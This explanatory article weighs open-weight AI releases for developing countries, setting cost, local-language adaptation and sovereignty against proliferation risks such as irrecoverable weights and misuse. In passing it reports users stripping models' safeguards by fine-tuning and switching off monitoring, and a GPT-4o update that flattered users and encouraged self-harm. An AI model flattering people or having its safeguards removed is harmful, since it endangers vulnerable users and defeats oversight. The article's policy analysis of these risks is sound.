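# Open-weight AI and the Global South: development access versus proliferation risk

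## What an open-weight model is and how the dispute began

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds. Anyone with the weights and a large enough computer can run the model without its developer's permission, alter it and give copies to others. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a partner, and people can use it only through those servers. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China have published weights, and so has Meta in the United States. Anthropic keeps its models closed, while OpenAI has released both kinds.

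People disagree about whether developers should keep publishing the weights of their most capable models, and the Global South has a large stake in the answer. The term refers to a political grouping of the countries of Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and developing Asia and Oceania. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert scientific assessment published in February 2026. Few governments or companies in these countries can afford that, so most will work with models built elsewhere. Many of their officials and analysts defend open weights as a route to affordable access, local-language systems and technological sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to use, adapt and govern a technology without another party's permission. Others, including some from the Global South, argue that the most capable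 models should stay closed or be released in stages, because nobody can recall or monitor weights once they are published.

### Open weights, open source and the steps between

People often call these models "open source", but most of them don't qualify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an open-source model as one released with its weights, code, training data and documentation, under terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. Experts still disagree about which of those components a developer must publish, and about whether any limit on use is compatible with the label. Most public releases don't meet any version of the definition, because the developer publishes the weights but withholds the training code and data. Meta's Llama models also carry restrictive licence conditions. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The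 State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition, asks for.

A team in Kampala can fine-tune an open-weight model, which means training the finished model further on a smaller dataset to change what it does, and may well improve the model's Luganda that way. But without the original training data, the team cannot check how much Luganda the model was first trained on, or what kind.

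There are several steps between a model that never leaves the laboratory and one that anybody can rebuild. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged them into six levels. The table below follows a later, seven-level version from the *International AI Safety Report*. An API, which appears twice in the table, lets software send requests to a model on someone else's servers, usually for a fee.

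| Level of access | What an outside user can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Connect other software to the model | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, on the provider's servers | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download, run and modify the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
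| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Also study how the developer trained it, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | All of this, for any purpose | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

People usually call the top four rows "closed". The boundaries lower down are less settled. Solaiman counted BLOOM, a multilingual model that more than a thousand researchers built together, as fully open, while the *International AI Safety Report* places it one step short of that because of its licence. Solaiman also pointed out that people who are allowed to download a model may not be able to run it. Ordinary consumer hardware cannot run the largest models.

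A developer can move a model down the table over time. In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step, with each step depending on risk tests. Once people can download the weights, however, the developer cannot move the model back up to a closed row. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organization Concordia AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call open-weight releases "one-directional" for this reason.

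### One list of properties, two cases

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) names five properties that distinguish open-weight models from closed ones: broader access, greater customizability, the ability to adapt and run the model locally, no way for the developer to rescind access, and no way for the developer to monitor or moderate use. Both sides of the dispute draw on these properties.

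The development case for open-weight models rests on access, customizability and local use. Anyone can obtain the weights, although Kapoor and colleagues note that a lack of expertise or affordable computing may still prevent people from using them. Users can change the model in more ways than an API would allow, such as by fine-tuning it, pruning parts of it, or storing its weights at lower numerical precision so that it runs on cheaper machines. Some closed developers also offer fine-tuning, but with fewer options and on their own terms. A hospital or bank that runs the model on its own hardware does not have to send confidential records to a company abroad. Tse and colleagues add that open weights also benefit places without reliable internet connections and speakers of languages that commercial developers might not prioritize. Localization, which means adapting a model to a country's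 languages, institutions and needs, draws on all of these advantages.

The opposing case concerns proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities to people who could not otherwise obtain them, and it starts from the developer's loss of control over a released model. Hosting sites can take the model down, but copies remain on private machines, and their owners can pass them on. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month from the sharing platform Hugging Face.

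The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. They may run it on their own computers, on a rented general-purpose cloud or through a company that specializes in hosting models. Only the specialized host can be expected to know which model its customers are running, and a developer who wants to watch for misuse has to ask that host to cooperate. With a closed model, the developer can see users' requests and suspend their accounts.

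Some of these properties are both benefits and dangers, however. Customizability also lets a user remove a model's safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop it from helping with serious harm. The developer's inability to withdraw access worries people concerned with misuse, but it protects users who fear being cut off. Closed developers can restrict or block access, and Kapoor and colleagues observe that they regularly retire old models, which makes some research impossible to repeat. If a health ministry builds a diagnostic service on an API, the service lasts only as long as the provider keeps offering that model to customers in that country, at a price the ministry can pay. With downloaded weights, the ministry still needs somewhere to run the model, but the developer cannot take it away. Monitoring can also be both a benefit and a danger, since a government may have good reasons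 for not wanting a foreign company to see its queries.

The two sides therefore agree on most of the effects of publishing a model's weights. They disagree about whether it is worse for a developer to lose control over unknown users or for users to lack control over their supplier.

### How far open models trail closed ones

How much that disagreement matters depends on how good the open models are. On broad public measures, the best open-weight model of 2026 performed as well as the best closed model had three to four months earlier. The lag is roughly twice as long on tests whose questions are not public.

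The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the lead of closed models at less than a year on prominent benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. Its chart uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 39 benchmarks, and the caption gives a lag of "approximately one year". Epoch AI, which maintains the index, found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, a gap in score similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That gap was slightly wider than in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The one-year figure in the February report therefore looks like an upper limit, even for the time it was published.

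Mozilla, an advocate of open source, reached almost the same figure as Epoch by a different method. It used data from METR, an evaluator that measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half of the time. The best closed models managed tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones did, and the closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months. A factor of 1.74 is about 0.8 of a doubling, so the open models lagged by 4.4 months. Mozilla describes the calculation as simplified.

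The newest estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones dates from 3 December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Its lag was 64 days when its weights were released a month earlier, and the count rises daily until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a buyer who will not use Chinese models faces a lag of about six months.

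Open models appear further behind the frontier on tests that developers cannot study beforehand. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months where the test questions were public and eight to ten where they were not. It attributes this to open-model developers tuning their models to the public tests or failing to keep the questions out of the training data. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through third-party hosts, which sometimes serve them badly, and this may exaggerate the difference. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, also put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in an April 2026 test.

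The argument about misuse depends more on models' hacking skill than on their average ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag of six to seven months for a newer model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3.

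It is hard to tell whether the gap is narrowing or widening. AISI saw it narrow in cybersecurity, and Mozilla's data showed open models improving faster than closed ones. Epoch saw the gap widen a little, and the LessWrong analysis found that it has grown since early 2025. All of these comparisons leave out any models the closed laboratories have built but not released.

Even if open-weight models trail closed ones by eight or ten months, a government that adopts them gives up less than a year of progress. A dangerous capability that first appears in a closed model may also be available for download within a year, which is why Casper and colleagues expect open-weight models to cross critical risk thresholds soon after closed ones do.

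### From security risk to development policy

The argument over release is older than any of these models. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, holding back the larger versions while it and outside partners studied possible harms. By Solaiman's count, large companies then increasingly kept their most powerful systems closed. Companies that tried partial access found it difficult to maintain. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, and the weights leaked twelve days later. Meta also struggled to limit who could use its first LLaMA model in March 2023.

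Governments took up the question at the first AI Safety Summit, in 2023. Linda Griffin, Mozilla's vice-president of global policy, says in Computer Weekly's *India AI Impact Summit* that participants vilified open source as a security risk. Griffin campaigns for open source, but the magazine's own account of the early summits is similar.

In the same year, a US executive order required the Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) delivered the report in July 2024 and advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for now.

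NTIA's chapter on foreign policy, *Geopolitical Considerations*, shows how Washington then saw the developing world. NTIA warned that rival states could use American weights for military and intelligence purposes and so get around US controls on chip exports. It called the marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add to what already exists, "unknown". It also said that open American models could deepen ties with "developing partners", who might then use rival countries' models less. NTIA treated developing countries mainly as places where American technology could spread, and said little about their own need for access or their fear of losing it.

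NTIA also assumed that the leading open models would be American. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed comparably to OpenAI's closed o1 on several benchmarks. By Raschka's measure, it was 130 days behind the closed frontier. Alibaba's Qwen models also gained ground that year, and in August OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. An American decision to withhold weights could no longer determine which models a ministry in Jakarta, or anyone else, could download.

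Opinion at the summits also shifted, a change Griffin dates to the Paris meeting of February 2025. A year later India hosted the next summit in Delhi, under the slogan "Welfare for all, happiness for all", and turned the agenda from safety towards economic development. Computer Weekly reported that open source moved "to the centre of sovereignty and development debates" there. Griffin attributed this partly to the setting. She argued that it had become clear in the Global South that only open models would give countries a realistic chance at AI's economic benefits. Eighty-eight countries and international organizations, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom, backed the non-binding closing declaration. Leading AI companies separately promised to improve testing of their systems in underrepresented languages.

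Leaders backed open source before they had agreed on what the term meant. Amanda Brock, who heads the industry body OpenUK, supported the declaration but complained that leaders who praised open source did not understand it. Her example was Sarvam AI, an Indian company with government funding, which launched models during the summit that it presented as open source. Brock looked at the terms, found a proprietary licence, and concluded that the models were neither open source nor open-weight.

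## The case for open weights as a route to development

Proponents of open weights argue that most countries cannot train an advanced model, but that adapting a published one costs far less. They conclude that published weights are the main way for these countries to build their own AI, and that restricting them would widen an existing gap. One of the fullest versions of this argument is in *The Open-Weight Paradox* by Gomes (2026), who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District. It is part of his wider claim that restriction moves risk elsewhere.

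### Who can train a model and who can adapt one

Gomes takes his evidence on training from a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins of public cloud regions, the sites where companies rent out computing power. Only 39 countries host one, and 30 of those countries have regions with GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. China and the United States together host 49 regions with GPUs, and the rest of the world has 52.

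Lehdonvirta and colleagues sort countries by the chips available in them. A "Compute North" country has chips suited to training models, a "Compute South" country has chips suited to inference (running models that are already trained), and a "Compute Desert" has no GPUs for rent. A developer in the Compute South can download a large model and run it nearby. A developer in a Compute Desert has to rent chips abroad or choose a model small enough for an ordinary server. Gomes recommends small models as a partial workaround.

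A count of public clouds leaves out the machines that governments, universities and companies keep for their own use. Gomes also cites Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers, which show a similar concentration, with about three-quarters of the world's capacity in the United States and about 15% in China.

Some developers can train a model even with scarce compute. The South African start-up Vambo AI trained MORENA from scratch for twelve African languages, according to *Vambo AI Releases MORENA, a 1.5B Open-Weight Model Trained From Scratch* (Whitehead, 2026). But MORENA has 1.5 billion weights, and the leading open models are hundreds of times larger. The first step of the argument therefore holds only for advanced models.

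The evidence that adaptation is cheap is stronger. The Ugandan organization Sunbird AI adapted Alibaba's Qwen 3 to Uganda's languages. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main training run for the larger version took about eight hours on eight GPUs. That would cost about $250 at $4 per GPU-hour, whereas a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The $250 excludes trial runs, later training stages and the work of collecting the text, which probably cost far more than the chips.

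The price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, and Gomes considers whether this will close the gap without open weights. He answers that training has not become cheap in the same way, and that a country that can afford an API does not gain the ability to adapt a model to its own languages and institutions. He adds that the country also comes to depend on a foreign platform. This last point will persuade only someone who already thinks that control matters, since a ministry that just wants a working chatbot may be content with the API.

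The final step, about restriction, came up in November 2024 at a private roundtable hosted by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS described the discussion in *An Open Door*, a paper funded by Meta, which publishes open weights itself. Advocates of open models said that such models let countries avoid the cost of initial training, and that a more varied group of developers would find more of a model's faults. Critics replied that malicious users could exploit the same openness. The advocates answered that closed models would not stop the worst actors, while innovators without money, skills or infrastructure would lose out. CSIS cites a projection that Latin America will receive 3% of AI's economic benefits, and that Africa, Oceania and the less developed Asian markets will receive a combined 8%.

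Nobody can withdraw weights once they are published, so a restriction would cut countries off only from later models. The damage would start small and grow as the models they already had fell behind.

### Access

Advocates make three claims for open weights. The first is that they give people in poorer countries access to capable AI at a price they can afford. Munga (2026) makes this case in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. She points out that open-weight models have no per-use fee. She argues that African developers are turning to Chinese models for practical reasons of cost and control, and warns against reading this as loyalty to China.

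The Nigerian insurance platform Curacel uses GLM, a family of open-weight models from Z.AI, to extract and classify data and to answer some customer questions, according to allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026). It still sends its more complex or sensitive work to Western models. In Kenya, Chinese systems digitize legal archives and automate banking services for a fraction of what the main American suppliers charge.

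The savings can be large. In a software engineering test, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 solved 69% of the tasks at an average of $3.99 each, while Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41. These figures come from Hugging Face's autumn 2026 survey of open models, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). On a scientific research test, however, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% against 63% for OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra, and most of the open models scored below 10%. A university laboratory in Lagos would therefore save less by switching than Curacel does.

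Low prices alone are a fairly weak argument for open weights. Many customers of an open-weight model pay a hosting company to run it rather than running it themselves. Competition between hosts helps keep the price down, but a closed developer could meet the same need by charging less.

The case for open weights is stronger where internet access is poor. Only a quarter of people in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable internet access, according to CSIS, and a cheaper API doesn't help a farmer who has no signal. Mozilla describes East African farmers who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis offline, from a model small enough to run on the phone.

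### Localization

Uganda has about 40 languages, and most of them offer little revenue to a company in California or Hangzhou. Akera and colleagues, who work at Sunbird AI, argue that global developers will always serve the largest languages first. They propose that a local team instead cover all the languages of one region in a single model. Neighbouring languages share vocabulary and structure, so training on text in one helps the model with the others. A team that speaks the languages will also notice errors sooner than a distant contractor.

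The team built Sunflower from two sizes of Qwen 3, with 14 billion and 32 billion weights. They had also tried models from Meta and Google, but allAfrica reports that Qwen understood Ugandan languages better. The team's own scores mostly support this. The unmodified Qwen 3 beat Google's unmodified Gemma 3 on three of four translation measures, though both did badly.

Much of the text the team needed was not on the web, so they scanned out-of-print books and school textbooks, transcribed more than 500 hours of talk shows from a local radio station, and collected dictionaries, proverbs and folklore. The cleaned text came to about 750 million characters. They first trained Qwen to predict this text, which taught it the languages, and then fine-tuned it on examples of instructions and good responses. The resulting model translated well but invented facts and sometimes repeated a word endlessly.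 Finally, the team used pairs of good and bad answers to train it to prefer the good ones.

For the main test, professional translators put 100 English sentences into each of 31 Ugandan languages. The sentences covered everyday subjects such as medical advice, banking and farming. The team scored each model from 0 to 1 by how closely its translations matched the professionals' wording. Averaged over translation into and out of English, the unmodified Qwen 3 scored 0.19 and the larger Sunflower 0.40. Sunflower was the most accurate model in 24 of the 31 languages. When translating into English, it averaged 0.435, slightly higher than Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.408.

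Adaptation improved the model's knowledge less than its translation. On multiple-choice questions in Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili, the larger Sunflower got 42% right, up from 28% for the unmodified Qwen but well short of the 65% that OpenAI's closed GPT-4o scored. Volunteers also found that Sunflower did not understand slang and sometimes replied in the wrong language. These results date from October 2025, and newer closed models may have overtaken Sunflower on translation as well.

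Sunflower now gives farmers weather forecasts and crop advice in more than 30 local languages. Akera and colleagues believe that teams in any country could repeat the method. Those teams would need money as well as open weights, since the Hewlett Foundation and Canada's International Development Research Centre paid for the work in Uganda.

Similar projects exist in Asia and Latin America. Sailor, from SEA AI Lab and the Singapore University of Technology and Design, is also based on Qwen and covers Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese, Malay and Lao. Because Singapore is a rich country, Sailor is better evidence that poorer countries' languages can benefit than that those countries can adapt models themselves. Alibaba's researchers built SeaLLM, their own model for the region, on an American model, Meta's Llama 2.

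In 2023, Ramon Pires and colleagues at the Brazilian company Maritaca AI reported that they had trained Meta's LLaMA further on Portuguese text, using 3% or less of the original training budget. Their largest model, Sabiá-65B, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 14 Portuguese datasets. They attributed most of the gain to specialized knowledge in the Portuguese text rather than to a better grasp of the language.

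### Sovereignty

A country could have cheap models that work in its languages and still have no say over them. In the United Nations University's *Open-source AI and the Choice Before Us*, Tshilidzi Marwala, the South African engineer who heads the university, describes the debate over openness as one about power, and asks who controls the assumptions inside an AI system and who benefits from them. In his view, an open system gives health ministries and start-ups autonomy because they can adapt it to local conditions and run it without continuing licence fees. He worries about a division between countries that build AI and countries that only use it, since the users will depend on other people's technical decisions.

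Giandana Gigena (2026), writing for the digital rights group Access Now in *Openness in AI development*, also calls openness a path to long-term independence and points to initiatives that give people more agency over AI. Njaaga reports in *Kenya researchers push African ownership of Chinese AI models* that researchers in Kenya want African governments to build homegrown systems on Chinese open models instead of importing finished products.

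How much independence a downloaded model gives depends partly on its licence. Of the Chinese models released in 2026 with more than 20 billion weights, 81% came with one of two standard licences that let anyone modify, redistribute and sell them, compared with 29% of American models of that size. These figures come from 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese business news report on Hugging Face's summer survey.

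Sunbird AI's later work shows what sovereignty can mean in practice. For a newer project, the team used Google's open-weight Gemma instead of Qwen. Munga gives practical reasons for the choice and allAfrica gives a political one, and both accounts may well be true. According to Munga, Gemma's smaller models cost about the same to train as Qwen 3 but need less compute to run, and they fit on phones. Developers can train them on speech as well as text, which matters where many people cannot read. allAfrica reports that Sunflower had produced answers favourable to Beijing about China's political system and avoided some sensitive questions.

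The team could change supplier without anyone's permission. Nobody could switch Sunflower off when they moved, and they could train another model on the text they had collected. But Sunflower's answers about China also support Marwala's concern about hidden assumptions. The team had chosen Qwen because it handled Ugandan languages well, and Sunflower inherited Alibaba's politics too. To fix this, they switched to a model from another large foreign company.

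Munga concludes that Washington could win developers back with a better product. Having two suppliers who want their business gives developers some protection, and allAfrica reports that many people in Africa prefer to work with both the Chinese and the Americans for that reason.

### What the adoption figures measure

Supporters of open weights often point to the number of derivatives, which are models made from an existing one. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models in its summer 2026 report, according to Constellation Research. By the autumn, the total for Qwen had passed 170,000, 凤凰网 reports. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in August (Fortune, 2026), about twice Hugging Face's summer count.

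These totals are good evidence that developers like building on Qwen. People added about 180 to 210 new derivatives a day through the first seven months of 2026, so the growth did not come only from excitement around new releases.

Counts of derivative models are poor evidence of development. Many derivatives are the same model in a different format. After Qwen and Google, the third-largest source of derivatives is Unsloth, an account that republishes other developers' models in compressed or ready-to-tune versions. 华尔街见闻 also reports that 85.6% of models on the platform had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories received 99.2% of all downloads. In September 2026, software agents created about one in seven new repositories. A hobbyist's compressed copy of Qwen counts as much as Sunflower, and the total does not record where a derivative's users live or whether it helped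 any of them.

The harm from a restriction would depend on the size of the models it covered. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for only 1%. Sunflower and Sailor are also well below 100 billion, so a rule that covered only the largest models would not affect the main localization cases. It might do more harm to companies like Curacel that want strong general models at a low price, because Z.AI and DeepSeek have published models with 700 billion weights or more.

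### Why some advocates want data and code as well

Most open-weight models are released without their training data, although Munga writes that people can run such a model "with its full training data". Some advocates of openness regard the omission as a serious shortcoming. Open Future's *Democratizing AI* (2024) argues that transparency and reproducibility "require more than releasing model weights".

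Sunbird AI's trouble with questions about China shows why training data matters. The team could see the slanted answers and could have tried to train them away, but it could not search Alibaba's training data for their source or for other slants. Marwala raises the same problem on a larger scale. Models trained mostly on text from the Global North absorb its perspectives and blind spots, and publishing the weights does not change that. He wants more research and data from underrepresented regions and languages, along with spending on education, infrastructure and governance.

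A few developers publish much more. The American institute Ai2 releases the code for its OLMo models and information about their training data, so others can study how it built the models and even rebuild them. Most countries lack the chips to rebuild a large model, for the reasons Gomes gives, but they could still inspect its data and use the published methods to train smaller models such as MORENA.

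Full openness about data can also conflict with sovereignty. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori. Mozilla notes that the broadcaster uses a licence under which the recordings stay with the communities that gave them. If the broadcaster published all its training data, those communities would lose control of the recordings.

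## The case for closed or staged release

Advocates of closed or staged release for the most capable models mostly accept that open weights have helped teams like Sunbird AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that without open weights, communities in low-resource regions risk exclusion from AI's benefits. Advocates object to openly releasing models capable enough to help someone cause serious harm, because a developer who discovers the danger after publishing such a model cannot undo the mistake.

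### Why developers cannot correct a dangerous release

Nobody can recall published weights, and the developer cannot see who is misusing them or cut anyone off. Users can also remove the model's safeguards, and Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models altered in this way are already in circulation.

Licences do little to prevent misuse. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes, according to *Beyond the Binary*, a report from a Brussels think tank (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025).

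A developer who finds a fault in an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. A clinic in Accra that built its records system on the faulty version would have the fault until someone there replaced the model, and a criminal who found the fault useful would keep using the old version.

Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users damaged a model's safeguards while adapting it, and they add that standard tests often miss such changes. A local team adapting a model may therefore need to repeat safety tests that the original developer had far more money to run.

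Closing a model does not guarantee control, since attackers could steal its weights, which would then be as hard to recall as published ones. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

### Why poorer countries may be more exposed

Some of the people who worry about highly capable AI come from the countries that open weights are supposed to help. Cecil Abungu, for example, coordinates the ILINA Program, an AI safety research group in Kenya. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) considers systems that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people, and what they could do to countries with weak institutions, recurring conflicts and economies that depend on cheap labour.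 The paper does not discuss open weights as such.

Armed conflict is the harm most directly tied to proliferation. Africa had more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in 2017. AI could give unskilled fighters abilities that once took training, make cyberattacks easier and, in time, help people without expertise develop biological weapons. Some researchers object that armed groups in poor countries lack the knowledge and computing power to use such systems. Abungu and colleagues answer that foreign governments already supply weapons to warring factions, that groups could also use smugglers or adapt commercial products, and that costs will fall, as they did for drones. Downloadable weights would make these systems even easier to get, although a group would still need hardware to run them.

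The paper also warns that AI could make authoritarian rule more durable. Officials could use it to watch dissidents continuously and censor what they write, and in many of these countries the courts, data protection laws and civil society organizations are too weak to stop them. A government that runs its own copy of a model does not need a foreign company's permission to do this. Technological sovereignty protects a health ministry from its supplier, but it would also protect a secret police force.

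The other four harms are lost export jobs, manipulation, the subordination of local cultures and, at worst, mass death caused by AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. As evidence of the risk of manipulation, Abungu and colleagues cite surveys in which people in Brazil, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in richer countries did. They doubt that local fine-tuning can do much to protect local cultures, because a model that has learned to treat a response as wrong is very hard to change. This seems to conflict with how easily users remove safeguards. But a model's whole outlook may be harder to change than its refusals, and Sunflower did inherit some of Qwen's political slant.

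Closed release would help with some of these harms more than others. A company can refuse to serve a militia, but it has less reason to turn away a paying government. A call centre in Manila loses its contracts whether or not the model that replaces its staff has public weights. Cultural subordination could get worse if local teams had fewer ways to adapt the models they use.

Abungu and colleagues have little faith in defences at the national border. People can get around a blocked website with a virtual private network, and the data centres that run a model may be in another country. As of late 2024, they knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI. They therefore want Global South governments to act while developers are still building the technology, by appointing expert study groups and forming coalitions to pressure leading AI companies and Western states.

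### Local developers as a source of risk

A dangerous model could also come from the Global South. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* that developers in countries such as India and Singapore could, deliberately or by mistake, fine-tune a powerful open model into one that is equally capable but less faithful to human values.

Abungu, Malonza and Adan draw their technical evidence from early chatbots. A team built Vicuna by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on 70,000 users' conversations with ChatGPT, and GPT-4, used as a judge, rated its answers at 92% of ChatGPT's quality. Abungu, Malonza and Adan acknowledge that later tests showed such models copied ChatGPT's confident style more than its knowledge. They rely more on Orca, which learned from a larger model's explanations and competed well with ChatGPT.

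Some places have the necessary skills. A 2023 index ranked India second in the world for AI talent and Singapore third for AI overall. South Africa came 55th, Nigeria 60th and Kenya last, at 62nd. The argument is therefore strongest for India and for Singapore, a rich city-state that Abungu's 2024 paper excludes from the Global South.

Abungu, Malonza and Adan propose that anyone who fine-tunes the most advanced models should assess the risks and report problems to a government agency, with lighter assessments for small developers at first. A fine-tuned model as capable as the leading models would need built-in monitoring and a controlled release. In practice, its weights would have to stay private, because users who download weights can switch monitoring off. The developer would also need official approval if the assessment found severe risk or great uncertainty. The stricter rules probably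 wouldn't apply to Sunflower, because it matches leading models only at translating Ugandan languages.

The three authors concede that the scheme needs capable, well-funded agencies, which most Global South countries lack, but argue that India and Singapore enforce their tax laws effectively and could enforce the scheme too. Kenya also has some of the legal groundwork, since its cybercrime law already imposes comparable reporting duties.

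### Marginal risk

The main reply to the case for closed release is that critics of open release should count only its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists.

Suppose a developer plans to publish a model that writes convincing scam messages in Portuguese. If people can already download several models that do this equally well, the release gives scammers almost nothing new, so its marginal risk is close to zero, however much harm scams do in Brazil. Now suppose the model is the first downloadable one that can break into a bank's network without an expert's help. Its marginal risk is high even if a closed model could do this months earlier, because the closed model's developer could refuse the request and suspend the account.

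This is a sensible way to judge a single release, but it can mislead when applied to a series of them. If each new model made attackers 5% more effective than the last, no single release would look alarming, yet after ten releases attackers would be 63% more effective. Bengio and colleagues warn about this accumulation of risk. A developer can always defend a release by comparing it with the previous model, even if it published that model itself.

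They also stress that the estimate depends on context, which includes a country's defences. A hacking tool might add little risk for a London bank that patches its software within days, but a great deal for a county hospital in Kenya that runs old software. A developer who considers only defences at home may underestimate the marginal risk abroad.

### Evidence of misuse

The clearest documented harm from open weights is synthetic child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making it.

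There is good evidence that cyberattackers use AI, but much less evidence of how much open weights help them. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies showing that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in their operations. Companies can produce these analyses because they can see how customers use their models. Nobody has an equivalent record for open-weight models, so a lack of similar reports is weak evidence that those models are safe.

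Capability tests fill part of this gap. The UK's AISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American systems at hacking. It still warned that the growing abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, also tested Kimi K3, but its estimate rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and has a wider margin of error than its estimates for other models. AI also helps defenders. In 2025, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for software flaws, reportedly stopped attackers from exploiting one.

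The evidence on biological weapons is more indirect. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop such a weapon. Özcan and colleagues compare reports from the US National Academies of Sciences and the research organization RAND. Both reports concluded that AI could not yet create a biological threat on its own and that users still needed considerable expertise. RAND, which looked at general language models, warned that they were rapidly approaching expert performance in biology. Those judgments date from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved a great deal since.

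Developers also disagree about what is safe to publish. In 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed Claude Opus 4 as potentially carrying a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, outperformed Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure knowledge of weapons, so the results do not prove that R1 was equally dangerous. Anthropic had not disclosed its tests, so outsiders could not run them on R1.

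OpenAI took more care with its open-weight gpt-oss models. Before release, it tested versions fine-tuned to behave as harmfully as possible and reported that even these stayed below its threshold for high risk. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test.

The argument that open weights add little marginal risk usually holds for weak models, because search engines, textbooks and older models offer much the same help. It becomes less convincing as models begin to provide help that once required an expert. The first open-weight model to do so would add a risk that no earlier one had created, and its developer might learn this only after releasing it.

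### Removing dangerous material before training

A developer can try to keep a dangerous skill out of a model. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro before it released the weights. Deccan Chronicle's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reported that the company, which announced the model in October 2026, called it its most capable open-weight model in the three-trillion-parameter class. Removing the material cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model had scored 33%.

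The removal doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. Without it, the score would have been 57.5 points higher than the previous model's, and the removal reduced that gain by only about a sixth. The published model still scored almost two and a half times as high as its predecessor. Moonshot made the release less dangerous than it would have been, but still gave anyone who could run the model a much better hacking tool than the one it replaced.

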